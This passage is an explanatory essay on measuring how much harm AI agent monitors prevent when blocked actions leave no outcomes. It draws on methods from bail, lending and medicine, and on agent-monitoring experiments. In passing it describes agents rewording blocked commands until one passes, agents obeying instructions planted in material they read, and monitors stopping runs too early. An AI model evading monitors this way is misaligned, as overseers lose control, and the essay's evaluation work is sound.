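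In 2021, journalists covering leaked company documents accused Facebook of deliberately ceasing to protect some users. The accusation is a strong one, because the people who see a threatening post never agreed to take part in the experiment and get little of the benefit. Releasing payments blocked as suspected fraud is easier to defend, since money can be repaid. But Manapat explains that the seller normally pays for a disputed charge, so a company in Stripe's position would have to reimburse sellers to bear the cost itself.

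The case for holdouts is that wrongful blocks also hurt people who never agreed to them. In the flat 5% release, eight of the roughly 100 released cases led to harm, so about 1,840 of the 2,000 blocks were probably mistakes. The eight harms may have been worth it, depending on how bad they were, if the operator then changes the threshold and spares hundreds of people a month a pointless interruption. They bring no such benefit if the operator would have kept the same threshold whatever the result.

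Giving a new safeguard to a few people is also easier to justify than taking an existing one away. A leaked Facebook plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, proposed testing crisis measures, including limits on resharing, for a month. It would apply them to 3% of users in most of the countries the company considered most at risk, with another 1% as a control group. Nobody in the control group would lose an existing protection. But the plan left out the United States, which invites the objection that the company was experimenting on people in more dangerous places.

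A holdout from one safeguard leaves the others running. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a critique from the University of Technology Sydney, makes this point about an experiment on Facebook around the 2020 US election. Meta had applied 63 emergency measures to all users, so the control group did not see Facebook as it normally runs. According to one re-analysis of a companion study, these measures cut untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by an estimated 24%. Similarly, if a coding agent's released commands are still subject to file permissions and a second monitor, the resulting harms measure what the first monitor adds to those protections, not what it would prevent alone.

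Users of AI agents can at least agree in advance to the release of blocked actions, perhaps in return for fewer interruptions, but colleagues who share their files and strangers who receive the agent's emails can't. That is a good reason to release only actions that affect no one but the person who agreed, even though the estimate then covers only those actions.

### Safer releases

An operator can run the randomly chosen actions in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the system, instead of releasing them. This harms nobody, so the operator could test all 2,000. A sandbox can show that a command deletes 300 files, but not whether anyone needed them. It works poorly for actions whose harm depends on other people, such as an email that discloses a client's data.

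Releasing only reversible actions keeps the real setting but can exclude harm by definition. In the running example, a loss counts as harm only if the owner can't restore it within a day. If the operator releases only deletions that it can undo within a day, it will find no harmful deletions, however reckless they were. It would have to count requests to restore files instead, as it would if it hid folders for 30 days rather than deleting them. It would still learn nothing about disclosures.

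Releasing a random share of only the blocked cases near the threshold avoids releasing the most alarming ones. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2021) study this approach for decisions such as lending in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*. Their lender accepts everyone above a cut-off score and a random share of applicants in a band just below it, and rejects everyone else. Lenders who learn only from the applicants they accept come to overestimate applicants' scores. Random acceptance at any score corrects this in the long run but means lending to some very risky applicants. Random acceptance within the band can also correct it, at a lower cost, if the scores follow a single-peaked curve of known shape and the lender is wrong only about the curve's location.

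An operator has little reason to trust such a curve for an AI monitor. High-scoring actions may include clumsy but harmless commands as well as deliberate sabotage, and borderline cases would not show how many there are of each. If the operator in the running example had released only the 90 borderline actions, it would estimate that 50 of the 1,500 borderline actions were harmful, but it would know nothing about the 500 high-scoring ones. The total number of harmful blocked actions could be anywhere from 50 to 550, so with 49 misses, recall could be anywhere from 51% to 92%.

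## Estimating hidden outcomes without random release

Many operators have never released a blocked action on purpose. In the running example, such an operator knows that about 49 of the 98,000 allowed actions did harm but has no outcomes for the 2,000 blocked ones. Without the monitor, the number of harmful actions could have been anywhere from about 49, if none of the blocked actions would have done harm, to about 2,049, if all of them would have. To narrow that range, the operator needs either past decisions that varied in strictness or an assumption about the blocked actions.

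### Contraction

Some bail judges are stricter than others, and *The Selective Labels Problem* uses that variation to compare a predictive model with the judges. Its method, contraction, starts from the most lenient judge, whose cases have the fewest missing outcomes. As an invented example, suppose two judges each see 100 defendants.

| | Released | Failed to appear | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
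| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 | 18% |
| Strict judge | 70 | 10 | 10% |
| Lenient judge's releases, cut to 70 by the new rule | 70 | 8 | 8% |

The failure rate is the number who failed to appear divided by all 100 defendants. An evaluator gets the last row as follows.

1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows how all of them behaved.
2. Rank them by risk, using the new rule.
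3. Remove the riskiest 20, which leaves 70, as many as the strict judge released.
4. Count the failures among those 70 and compare them with the strict judge's.

Ten of the 20 removed defendants had failed to appear, which leaves 8 failures. At the same release rate, the rule has a failure rate of 8% and the strict judge 10%. With only 100 defendants each, that difference could easily be luck, so a real comparison needs a lenient judge with many more cases.

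Contraction uses only observed outcomes, and it works even if judges rely on impressions that aren't in the case files. Its main assumption is that cases reach the judges as if at random. If the court sent the riskiest defendants to the strict judge, that judge could have the higher failure rate despite making better decisions. Contraction also can't assess a rule more lenient than the most lenient judge, because removing people from the 90 that judge released can't show what would happen if a judge released 95.

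A less obvious problem is that contraction assumes the rule would also detain the ten defendants whom the lenient judge detained. If the rule would have released four of them, and all four had failed to appear, its failure rate could be as high as 12%, worse than the strict judge's. The comparison is therefore most reliable when the rule and the lenient judge would detain mostly the same defendants.

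In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2023) ask what such data can show about all defendants, including those whom judges detained. They treat the choice of judge as an instrumental variable, which affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. They prove that random assignment alone doesn't determine how many defendants would fail if judges released everyone, but it does put bounds on the number.

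The lenient judge saw 18 failures and detained 10 people, so between 18% and 28% would have failed. The strict judge's cases give a range of 10% to 40%, which doesn't narrow the first range. But a strict judge's cases can sometimes narrow it. If a third judge released 78 of 100 defendants and 4 failed, then 74 behaved well, so at most 26% of all defendants would have failed.

An exact answer requires a further assumption. The lenient judge released 20 more people than the strict one and saw 8 more failures. If the strict judge would also have detained everyone the lenient judge did, 40% of those 20 people failed. The exact formula in the paper divides the same two numbers and applies the resulting 40% to every defendant. That is correct only if the unrecorded traits that affect how much a defendant's release depends on the choice of judge are unrelated to the defendant's risk. The assumption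 fails in this example because, given the lenient judge's record, the overall failure rate can be at most 28%. Chen and colleagues think the assumption is often implausible. In their test on 10,459 loan applications with ten simulated loan officers, classifiers trained on the ranges did better than those trained with the exact formula, even when the simulation satisfied the assumption.

### Monitors in place of judges

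An AI company may already have data like this. If it first rolled out a new version of its monitor to a random share of users, two monitors of different strictness handled comparable traffic for a while. Suppose the same monitor handled 100,000 actions at each of two thresholds, and harm occurred at the rates in the running example.

| Threshold | Blocked | Harmful among the allowed | Harmful if there had been no monitor |
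|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2,000 | 49 | 49 to 2,049 |
| Lenient | 500 | 99 | 99 to 599 |

The lenient threshold narrows the range from 2,000 actions to 500. The comparison also suggests that about 50 of the 1,500 actions between the two thresholds are harmful. To evaluate a third monitor by contraction, the operator would take the 99,500 actions that the lenient threshold allowed, remove the 1,500 that the third monitor scores highest, and compare the remaining harm with the strict threshold's 49.

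These estimates depend on how the traffic was divided. If the operator gave the strict threshold to new accounts, or switched to it after an incident, the two groups would differ in more than the threshold. Comparing strict and lenient human reviewers of flagged actions can have the same problem, since a reviewer on the night shift may see requests from different countries. The estimates also assume that the monitor affects outcomes only by blocking actions. If the strict version gives the agent longer explanations, the agent may behave differently for the rest of the task. Assigning each whole task to one threshold and studying the first block in each, as with counterfactual logging, avoids part of this problem.

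Monitors have a major advantage over judges because an operator can run two of them on the same action. Suppose an old and a new monitor would each block 2,000 of 100,000 actions, but only 600 would be blocked by both. The 1,400 that only the old monitor would block went ahead in the new monitor's half of the traffic, where the operator can check what they did. Only the outcomes of the 600 that both would block stay hidden. If the log holds both verdicts for every action, the operator can therefore learn more from two monitors that often disagree than from two thresholds on the same score.

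### One fixed threshold

An operator who has only used one threshold has no overlap, because every action above it was blocked. The closest substitutes for those blocked actions are the allowed actions just below the threshold. Economists call this kind of comparison regression discontinuity, and it relies on cases just above and just below the threshold being nearly alike.

In the stratified review of allowed actions, about 26 of the 2,000 just below the threshold were harmful, or 1.3%. Blocked actions just above the threshold are probably harmful at about the same rate. This rate is informative only about borderline actions, because a good monitor prevents most of its harm well above the threshold. Applying it to all 2,000 blocked actions would give 26 harms, while the estimate from random release was 160.

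The method is better suited to measuring lost work, because the operator can see whether a task was finished whether or not an action was blocked. If 20% of tasks go unfinished when their highest score is just below the threshold and 40% do when it is just above, a block at the threshold makes about one task in five fail. Even this comparison is unreliable if agents reword blocked commands until one gets through, because the actions just below the threshold would then include many reworded versions of actions that scored just above it.

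### When experts agree

An evaluator can fill in missing outcomes with expert judgement. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes doing so only where experts nearly always make the same decision. Other corrections fail in these cases. For example, defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release, so there may be no released defendants to compare them with.

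The method first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the predicted chance that an expert would let the outcome be seen is very low, such as below 5%, the method treats the experts' prediction as the true outcome. It then uses weighting to correct for the outcomes that are still missing, assuming that the data include all the relevant information the experts had.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers choose which referrals to investigate, and the researchers could see whether a child was placed outside the home within two years only for investigated referrals. On the real data, filling in outcomes did not change overall performance, probably because the model found few referrals that workers would almost certainly dismiss. It helped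 a great deal on partly artificial data, but the researchers had constructed those data so that confident dismissals were always correct. The test therefore does not show whether that assumption is true in practice. In simulations, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that a related method did best in every case except its "failure mode".

Experts can agree and still be wrong if they all lack the same information. In the running example, adding more reviewers wouldn't correct the overestimate of 400 harmful blocked actions if none of them could see the backups. Several monitors built on the same language model are even less independent than those reviewers, and repeated identical verdicts from one monitor show only that it is consistent.

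Experience doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. Overrides are disagreements, so this is only indirect evidence about cases where everyone agrees, but it is still a reason to check reviewers against known outcomes first.

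### Guessing who would have recovered

Doctors face a severe version of this problem with patients who remain in a coma after cardiac arrest. If they withdraw life support because recovery seems unlikely, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the prediction was right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients at one hospital. The outcome under continued treatment was unknown for 1,429 of them, because 867 had life support withdrawn and 562 died of another complication, such as organ failure.

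For each of those 1,429 patients, three to five experts had read a case summary and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive with continued treatment. They chose one of seven ranges, from no chance to more likely than not. Shen and colleagues then separately compared how accurately prediction models performed for patients with known outcomes and how closely they matched the experts' average estimate for the rest.

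| Neural network | Ranking of known patients (AUROC, higher is better) | Squared error on known patients (lower is better) | Average distance from the experts on unknown patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Trained to match the experts closely | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The two models are about equal on AUROC (first column), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who recovered above one who didn't. AUROC doesn't measure whether the probabilities are realistic. For patients with unknown outcomes, the model trained only on known outcomes gave probabilities of recovery far above the experts' estimates. Most of the patients in its training data recovered (726 of 1,068), so it may well have been too optimistic about the others.

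But the model that matched the experts did so partly by giving almost everyone a low chance of recovery, including patients who recovered. Its squared error on patients whose outcomes were known was 0.407, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50% for everyone, so matching the experts doesn't make it the better model. The experts may also share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment, and Shen and colleagues don't treat the experts' estimates as true outcomes.

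An evaluator of a monitor could copy two parts of this design. The first is to report results for allowed actions, which have outcomes, separately from results for blocked actions, which have only reviewers' opinions. The second is to ask reviewers for probabilities. A reviewer who gives a 30% chance that a deletion would destroy the only copy of a file conveys more than one who has to call the deletion harmful or harmless. Labelling every blocked action harmful would be much worse, because a new monitor trained on those labels would mostly learn to imitate the old one.

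### Worst cases and odds

The range of 49 to 2,049 assumes nothing about the blocked actions, but it relies on the estimate of 49. That estimate came from a sample, and the true number could be anywhere from 16 to 114, so the full range is 16 to 2,114. Reviewing more allowed actions would reduce the uncertainty about the 49 but would not narrow the gap of 2,000.

Such a wide range can still be enough to settle some decisions. Suppose a new monitor would allow 10 of the 2,000 blocked actions but stop about 30 of the 49 missed harms. Even if all 10 were harmful, there would be about 20 fewer harms. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) develop a similar argument in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* for algorithms that have to be both accurate and fair. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they work out when the data show that an existing algorithm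 does not offer the best available trade-off. In those cases, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

If the operator wants a narrower range, it has to limit how different the blocked actions can be. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, does this with odds, which here are the ratio of harmful to harmless cases. The evaluator chooses a number Γ and assumes that the odds of harm among hidden cases are at most Γ times, and at least 1/Γ times, the odds among observed cases with the same recorded features. If a share *p* of the observed cases is harmful, the highest possible share among the hidden ones is

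Γ*p* / (1 − *p* + Γ*p*)

In the running example, *p* is 49/98,000, or 0.05%. With Γ = 20, at most 0.99% of the blocked actions are harmful, or about 20 of the 2,000. The total without the monitor is then at most about 69.

| Γ | Most harmful actions among the 2,000 blocked | Most harmful actions without the monitor | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 20 | 20 | 69 | 29% |
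| 174 | 160 | 209 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 667 | 716 | 93% |
| No limit | 2,000 | 2,049 | 98% |

A limit of Γ = 20 would have been too low, even though it is well above the 2 and 3 that Mansouri uses for loans. Random release found an 8% harm rate among blocked actions, which implies an odds ratio of about 174. With Γ = 20, the operator would have concluded that the monitor prevented at most 20 harms, when the best estimate was 160.

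The limit is misleading because the odds ratio between blocked and allowed actions also measures how good the monitor is. Medical researchers judge tests by the same number, which they call the diagnostic odds ratio. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and blocks 1% of harmless ones has a ratio of 891. An operator who sets Γ to 20 assumes that the monitor's recall is at most 29%, and the low estimate of prevented harm follows from that assumption. Loan officers can't predict default nearly as well as a good monitor can detect a dangerous command, so limits that suit lending are far too tight for monitors.

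An operator could instead base Γ on the monitor's results in tests with known answers. A recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% would give a ratio of 196. But that number applies to live traffic only if the harmful test cases are as easy to recognise as real ones. It is safer to show the result for several values of Γ, as in the table, and to state the recall each one assumes.

### Hidden Tails

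Mansouri uses the odds limit to study a model's largest errors. These are measured by conditional value-at-risk, the average error among the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. The average error over everyone can be low even if a model is badly wrong about a few cases.

Missing outcomes can make two opposite models look identical by this measure. In one of the paper's examples, outcomes are known for a quarter of cases, half of them 0 and half 1. One model always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and the measure is the error rate in each model's worst half of cases. If every hidden outcome is 0, the first model's error rate is 25% and the second's is 100%. If every hidden outcome is 1, the rates swap. The records are the same either way, so collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal which model is better.

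Mansouri derives the exact range of tail risk consistent with the data for a given Γ, then widens it to account for sampling error. In a simulation, raising the number of observations from 1,000 to 100,000 shrank the average width of the full range from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

The method requires overlap, but the paper's data from LendingClub, an online lender, lacked it. Of 390,644 applications in 2012, 180,903 came from people with credit scores below 660, and none of those led to a loan. Mansouri applied a repayment model based on issued loans to these applicants, so the results for nearly half of the applications are extrapolations.

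This problem is worse when a monitor uses a fixed threshold. If the recorded features include the monitor's score, no allowed action has the same features as a blocked one, so there is no overlap. Leaving out the score can restore overlap, because some deletions are allowed and some are blocked. But the blocked deletions then differ from the allowed ones in their scores, which are supposed to predict harm, so Γ has to be large.

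Mansouri tested the method on the loans with known repayment by hiding about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, with a true Γ of 3. When the analysis assumed a Γ below 2, the estimated ranges never contained the true tail risk. At the correct value, they contained it in 11 to 14 of the 20 trials, depending on the model and the tail, and in 19 or 20 after an allowance for sampling error. When the analysis assumed that hidden and observed loans were alike (Γ = 1), it gave an answer in all 120 comparisons between models, but 16 were wrong. With Γ = 3, it settled 37 of the 60 comparisons for the worst 5% of cases, all correctly.

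In the same data, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity when the method chose the cases, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. The method favours cases whose outcome is most uncertain and would change the tail risk most, relative to the resources needed to recover it.

An operator who can investigate only some blocked actions could use the same principle. Suppose 1% of allowed deletions and 0.01% of allowed file reads are harmful. With Γ = 20, the chance that a blocked deletion is harmful could be anywhere from 0.05% to 17%, while the chance for a blocked file read is at most 0.2%. For the same effort, investigating a blocked deletion removes more than 80 times as much ambiguity about the number of harms as investigating a blocked file read.

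However, the loan outcomes already existed, and Mansouri had only hidden them. A hospital can also recover outcomes for patients treated elsewhere if their records can be linked. A blocked action has no outcome to recover, so the operator would have to generate one by running the action on a copy of the system. Reducing ambiguity is also a poor goal in itself. Mansouri points out that a model that always predicts 50% has no ambiguity and a lower tail risk than any fitted model in the paper, but a much higher average error.

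### Monitors in series

Some safeguards have several stages. In the system described earlier, for example, a probe that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Medical screening often works the same way. A doctor might examine a patient for breast cancer, order a mammogram if something seems wrong, and then, if the mammogram is worrying, order a biopsy, which is the only step that reveals whether the patient has cancer.

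*A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) models all the stages together. At each stage, the doctor estimates the patient's risk from the recorded information and from unrecorded signs, such as slurred speech. The patient moves on if that estimate exceeds the stage's threshold. The model learns the risks and the thresholds at the same time, from both the decisions and the outcomes.

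In 1,000 simulations, the model's estimates of how each feature affects risk had an average error of 0.06, compared with 0.21 for the best standard regression. The simulated patients followed the model's own assumptions, which gave it an advantage it might not have in practice. Sadhuka and colleagues also applied the model to emergency visits at a Boston hospital, where the data recorded deaths only among admitted patients. They estimated that doctors sent women to intensive care at a mortality risk of 5.1% and men at 4.5%. The data contain no outcomes for discharged patients that could confirm the underlying risk estimates.

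The pattern is reversed for AI monitors, because outcomes are missing for the cases that reach the last stage and are blocked. Suppose a first monitor escalates 5,500 of the 100,000 actions in the running example, and a second blocks 2,000 of those and clears the other 3,500.

| | Actions | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Not escalated | 94,500 | 9 |
| Escalated, then cleared | 3,500 | 40 |
| Escalated, then blocked | 2,000 | unknown |

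The second monitor provides some overlap that a single monitor wouldn't, because it cleared 3,500 suspicious actions and so lets the operator see what happened after a high score from the first monitor. About 1.1% of these actions did harm, over 100 times the rate among actions that the first monitor let pass. But the second monitor cleared them because they looked safer than the ones it blocked, so 1.1% is probably too low for the blocked actions. At that rate, only 23 of the 2,000 blocked actions would be harmful, compared with the 160 that random release suggested.

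A model like that of Sadhuka and colleagues could adjust for this by estimating how much information the second monitor has that the first lacks. It would have to assume a shape for the distribution of risk above the blocking threshold, where every action was blocked. It also treats the decision-maker's risk estimates as correct on average. An evaluator who assumed this of a monitor would be taking for granted that its high-scoring blocks were justified.

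## Safeguards that stop an agent partway through a task

The methods described so far treat each action as a separate case, but many safeguards end the whole task at the first alarm. If a monitor stops a coding agent at step 12, nobody sees what the agent would have done next. It might have noticed its mistake, asked the user for permission, or done more damage, such as deleting backups.

The earlier a safeguard stops an agent, the less evidence there is to show whether the stop was justified. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the right time to stop as between the first visible sign of danger and the turn at which harm becomes irreversible. The researchers marked both points in 1,139 simulated runs, all of which led towards harm, and had 16 language models read each run turn by turn and decide when to stop it. On average, the models stopped 46.6% of runs before the first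 sign and only 0.4% too late. The best model stopped at the right time and named the right risk in 41% of runs. Someone reviewing an early stop would see only harmless steps and might call it a false alarm, even though the run was heading for harm.

### Censored runs

In survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death, a case is censored if observation ends before the outcome is known. A run that the monitor stops is censored in the same way. Let *L* be the step at which a run would do harm if nothing stopped it, and *C* the step at which the monitor would stop it. The log records only whichever comes first, so for a stopped run we know that no harm had occurred by step *C*, but not what would have happened later.

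Suppose the operator in the running example sets the monitor to end a task at the first alarm. Of 10,000 tasks, the monitor ends 500, and 20 of the 9,500 that finish cause harm. Suppose also that 40 of the 500 would have caused harm if allowed to finish, which the operator can't know.

| How the operator treats the 500 stopped runs | Estimated harms without the monitor | Harms it seems to prevent |
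|---|---|---|
| As prevented disasters | 520 | 500 |
| As harmless runs | 20 | 0 |
| Leaves them out and scales up the rest | 21 | 1 |
| True figures | 60 | 40 |

Counting every run the monitor stopped as harmful greatly overstates the harm, while counting them all as harmless understates it. Leaving the stopped runs out is hardly better than counting them as harmless, because it assumes they were as safe as the runs the monitor let finish.

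Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring*, calculate the size of the first error, counting every stop as a harm. Let *S* be the chance that a run would get past a given step without harm, and *G* the chance that nothing has stopped it by then. If stops are unrelated to danger, the error produces an estimate of *S* × *G* instead of *S*. If *S* is 99% and *G* is 95%, the estimate is about 94%, so the harm rate appears to be about 6% when it is really 1%.

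### A weight for every alarm

An operator who sometimes lets runs continue past an alarm can weight the ones that finish, as with the random release of single actions. The weight for a run is a product over its steps. At each step the agent proposes an action with some probability, the monitor lets the run continue with probability π, and the environment responds with some probability. Multiplying all of these gives the probability of the whole run. Without the monitor, the product is the same except that every π is 1. Dividing the second product by the first cancels everything but the monitor's decisions:

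*w* = 1 / (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_T)

A run always continues past a step without an alarm, so π = 1 and the weight doesn't change. If a run has a one in ten chance of continuing past each alarm, a run that finishes after three alarms has a weight of 1/0.1³, or 1,000. It stands for 1,000 runs, of which the monitor stopped about 999.

The agent's own probabilities cancel only because the agent is the same in both products and, given the same history, acts the same way with or without a monitor. An evaluator who uses one agent's logs to judge another also needs the probability of every action under both agents. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the logged agent's probabilities are usually unavailable, because the logs may mix different models, prompts and versions. Its method instead learns a model of the logged runs and uses it to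 simulate new ones.

Weights that multiply soon become unusable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the "curse of horizon", because the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose that, of the 500 stopped tasks in the example, 450 would have raised one alarm in total, 45 would have raised two, and 5 would have raised three. If runs continue past each alarm one time in ten, about 45 one-alarm tasks finish each month. On average, a two-alarm task finishes roughly every other month, and a three-alarm task once in 200 months.

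A standard check is the effective sample size, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) defines as

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. In a month when 9,500 tasks finish without an alarm and 45 finish after one alarm, it is about 7,070. If one more task finishes after three alarms, the effective sample size drops to about 120, because that task has a weight of 1,000. If that task does harm, it adds 1,000 to the estimated number of harms.

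Drawing one random number per task, as for retried actions, avoids this. If a tenth of tasks are exempt from stopping, every exempt task that raises an alarm has a weight of 10, however many alarms it raises. But one in ten of the three-alarm tasks then runs to the end, instead of one in 1,000, and about 4 of the 40 harms occur.

If an alarm always stops the run, π is zero and no weight exists. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) points out that more logs from the same system don't help, because they never contain what comes after an alarm. It proposes adding a limited number of test runs, called probes, aimed at situations that the logs rarely cover. To choose the probes, Li, Bi and Ding square each situation's share of steps under the system being evaluated, divide by its share of the data, and add up the results. The bound on the estimate's squared error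 is proportional to this sum, which is 1 when the shares match. Suppose 10% of steps would come after an alarm if there were no monitor. The sum is 1.8 if such steps make up 1% of the data, about 11 if they make up 0.1%, and infinite if the data contains none.

A probe still has to reach the dangerous situation by a route the system could really take, so an evaluator can't generate examples of what follows a third alarm at will. Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids, a lunar-landing game and recorded driving, where different runs pass through similar situations. Runs of a language-model agent are much less likely to do so, because the agent's situation includes everything it has read and done so far.

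### Weights for stops that nobody randomised

Survival analysts have a way to estimate the missing probabilities from the data, called inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. If 100 runs have similar records at step 5 and the monitor stops 20 of them, each of the other 80 gets a weight of 100/80, or 1.25, to stand in for the runs that stopped. The same happens at later steps, and the weights multiply. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, a paper on clinical trials, gives the general formula, where *p*ₖ is the estimated chance of being stopped at step *k*, given the record so far:

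*W* = 1/(1 − *p*₁) × 1/(1 − *p*₂) × … × 1/(1 − *p*ₜ)

Runs that continued can be used to estimate what would have happened in stopped runs if stopped and continuing runs with the same record are equally dangerous. Monitors stop runs because they look dangerous, so the record has to contain everything that both influenced the decision to stop the run and predicts harm.

Liver transplants pose the same problem, because nobody can observe how long a transplant recipient would have lived without one. Eurotransplant, which allocates donor organs in several European countries, ranks patients by a score based on blood tests, so the sickest tend to get a liver first. Among patients who joined the list with the lowest scores, 12% had a transplant within 90 days, compared with 65% of those with the highest. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* (de Ferrante,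 van Rosmalen and colleagues, 2024) partly corrects for the missing outcomes by weighting the patients who were still waiting to represent similar ones who had left the list. The weighting raised the estimated risk of dying within 90 days by about 10 percentage points. It didn't make the score better at ranking patients, so an evaluator who checked only the ranking would have missed that the risk had been underestimated.

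de Ferrante and colleagues also explain how the assumption fails. Blood tests taken after a patient joins the list affect both the risk of death and the chance of a transplant, so an analysis that ignores them is biased. An evaluator would make the same mistake by estimating the chance of a stop from the user's request alone when the monitor also reads every command.

Livers are scarce, so of two equally sick patients, one may get a transplant while the other waits, and the waiting patient's outcome helps show what would have happened to the other without a transplant. A monitor with a fixed threshold treats runs with the same score the same way, so it leaves no such comparison. People who decide when to stop a run may stop one and let a similar one continue, but like bail judges, they may act on information that isn't in the log.

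*Mitigating selection bias in organ allocation models* avoids a lack of overlap in lung-transplant data by excluding patients who had almost no chance of a transplant. For a monitor, the equivalent would be to exclude the runs it was certain to stop, but those are the runs the operator wants to know about. According to *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, the weighting can give wide confidence intervals even when all its assumptions hold.

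### How agents react to a block

Many safeguards block one action and let the agent continue. The run is then uncensored, but it differs from the run that would have happened without the block because the agent now has information that its action failed.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, followed agents to the end of the task. They tested AttriGuard, a monitor meant to keep agents from obeying instructions in material they read, in 420 runs across 14 tasks. In one condition, where that material conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome they were tracking occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the monitor and 2 of 70 with it.

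The monitor blocked 13 proposals for the unauthorised action. In 12 of those cases, the agent went on to do what the user had authorised, so a correct block usually saved the task as well as preventing the harm. The monitor also blocked 9 proposals that the user had authorised. In all 9 cases, the user never got the authorised outcome, so the wrongful blocks led to failed tasks rather than just a retry.

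These counts don't show what the blocks caused. Some of the 9 runs might have failed anyway, since 32 of the 70 runs without the monitor also failed to produce the authorised outcome. It is safer to compare all the runs with the monitor to all those without it. The authorised outcome occurred in 47 runs with the monitor and 38 without it, but because there were only 14 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from −11 to +39 percentage points.

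What the agent learns from a block also matters. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five small language models on customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. A monitor checked every proposed tool call against written rules. One version of the monitor reported only that the call had not gone through, while another also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

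| | No monitor | Bare refusal | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | – | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions later carried out within the rules | – | 34 | 48 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The loss of completed tasks was statistically significant when the refusal gave no reason, but not when it gave one. Evaluators should therefore treat the wording of a refusal as part of the safeguard and repeat the test if the wording changes.

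The same experiment shows that a count of blocks can greatly overstate what a monitor prevents. The two versions blocked 1,702 calls between them. In the runs without a monitor, Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 forbidden calls that went through and changed something. There were half as many of these runs, so the comparable figure is at least 66, and there may have been as many as 26 blocks for each violation prevented. Agents often repeated a blocked call, and 551 of the blocked calls were invalid, mostly attempts to use tools on the customer's own device.

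### Recoveries and disruptions

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or ruin one that would have succeeded. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects by running agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model trained to predict failure. On tasks it had not seen in training, the critic predicted failure very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. In the "rollback" design, when the critic predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. In the "append" design, the system let the action stand and added a warning. The critic could intervene up to three times per task.

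One set of 100 questions, answered by the model Qwen-3-8B, came out as follows.

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | 35 | 7 (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without it | 11 (disruptions) | 47 |

Let *p* be the failure rate without the critic, *r* the share of failures it recovers and *d* the share of successes it disrupts. The change in the success rate is

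*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). Here *p* is 42%, *r* is 7/42 or 17%, and *d* is 11/58 or 19%. The critic would help only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time. The agent failed less often than that, so the critic made its results worse, by four questions in 100.

Vasudev and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, with two versions of each design. The table shows success rates without the critic and with the best of the four variants.

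| | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA (research tasks with tools) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The critic helped only slightly, and only where agents nearly always failed. All the disruptions came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One agent was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*. It had the right answer immediately, but after three interruptions it ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax-M2.1 runs on HotPotQA that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

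Interruptions based on the critic's good predictions worked little better than random ones. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without interruption, 51% with the critic, and 49% with equally frequent random interruptions. An operator who knew only the critic's AUROC would have expected far better results from it.

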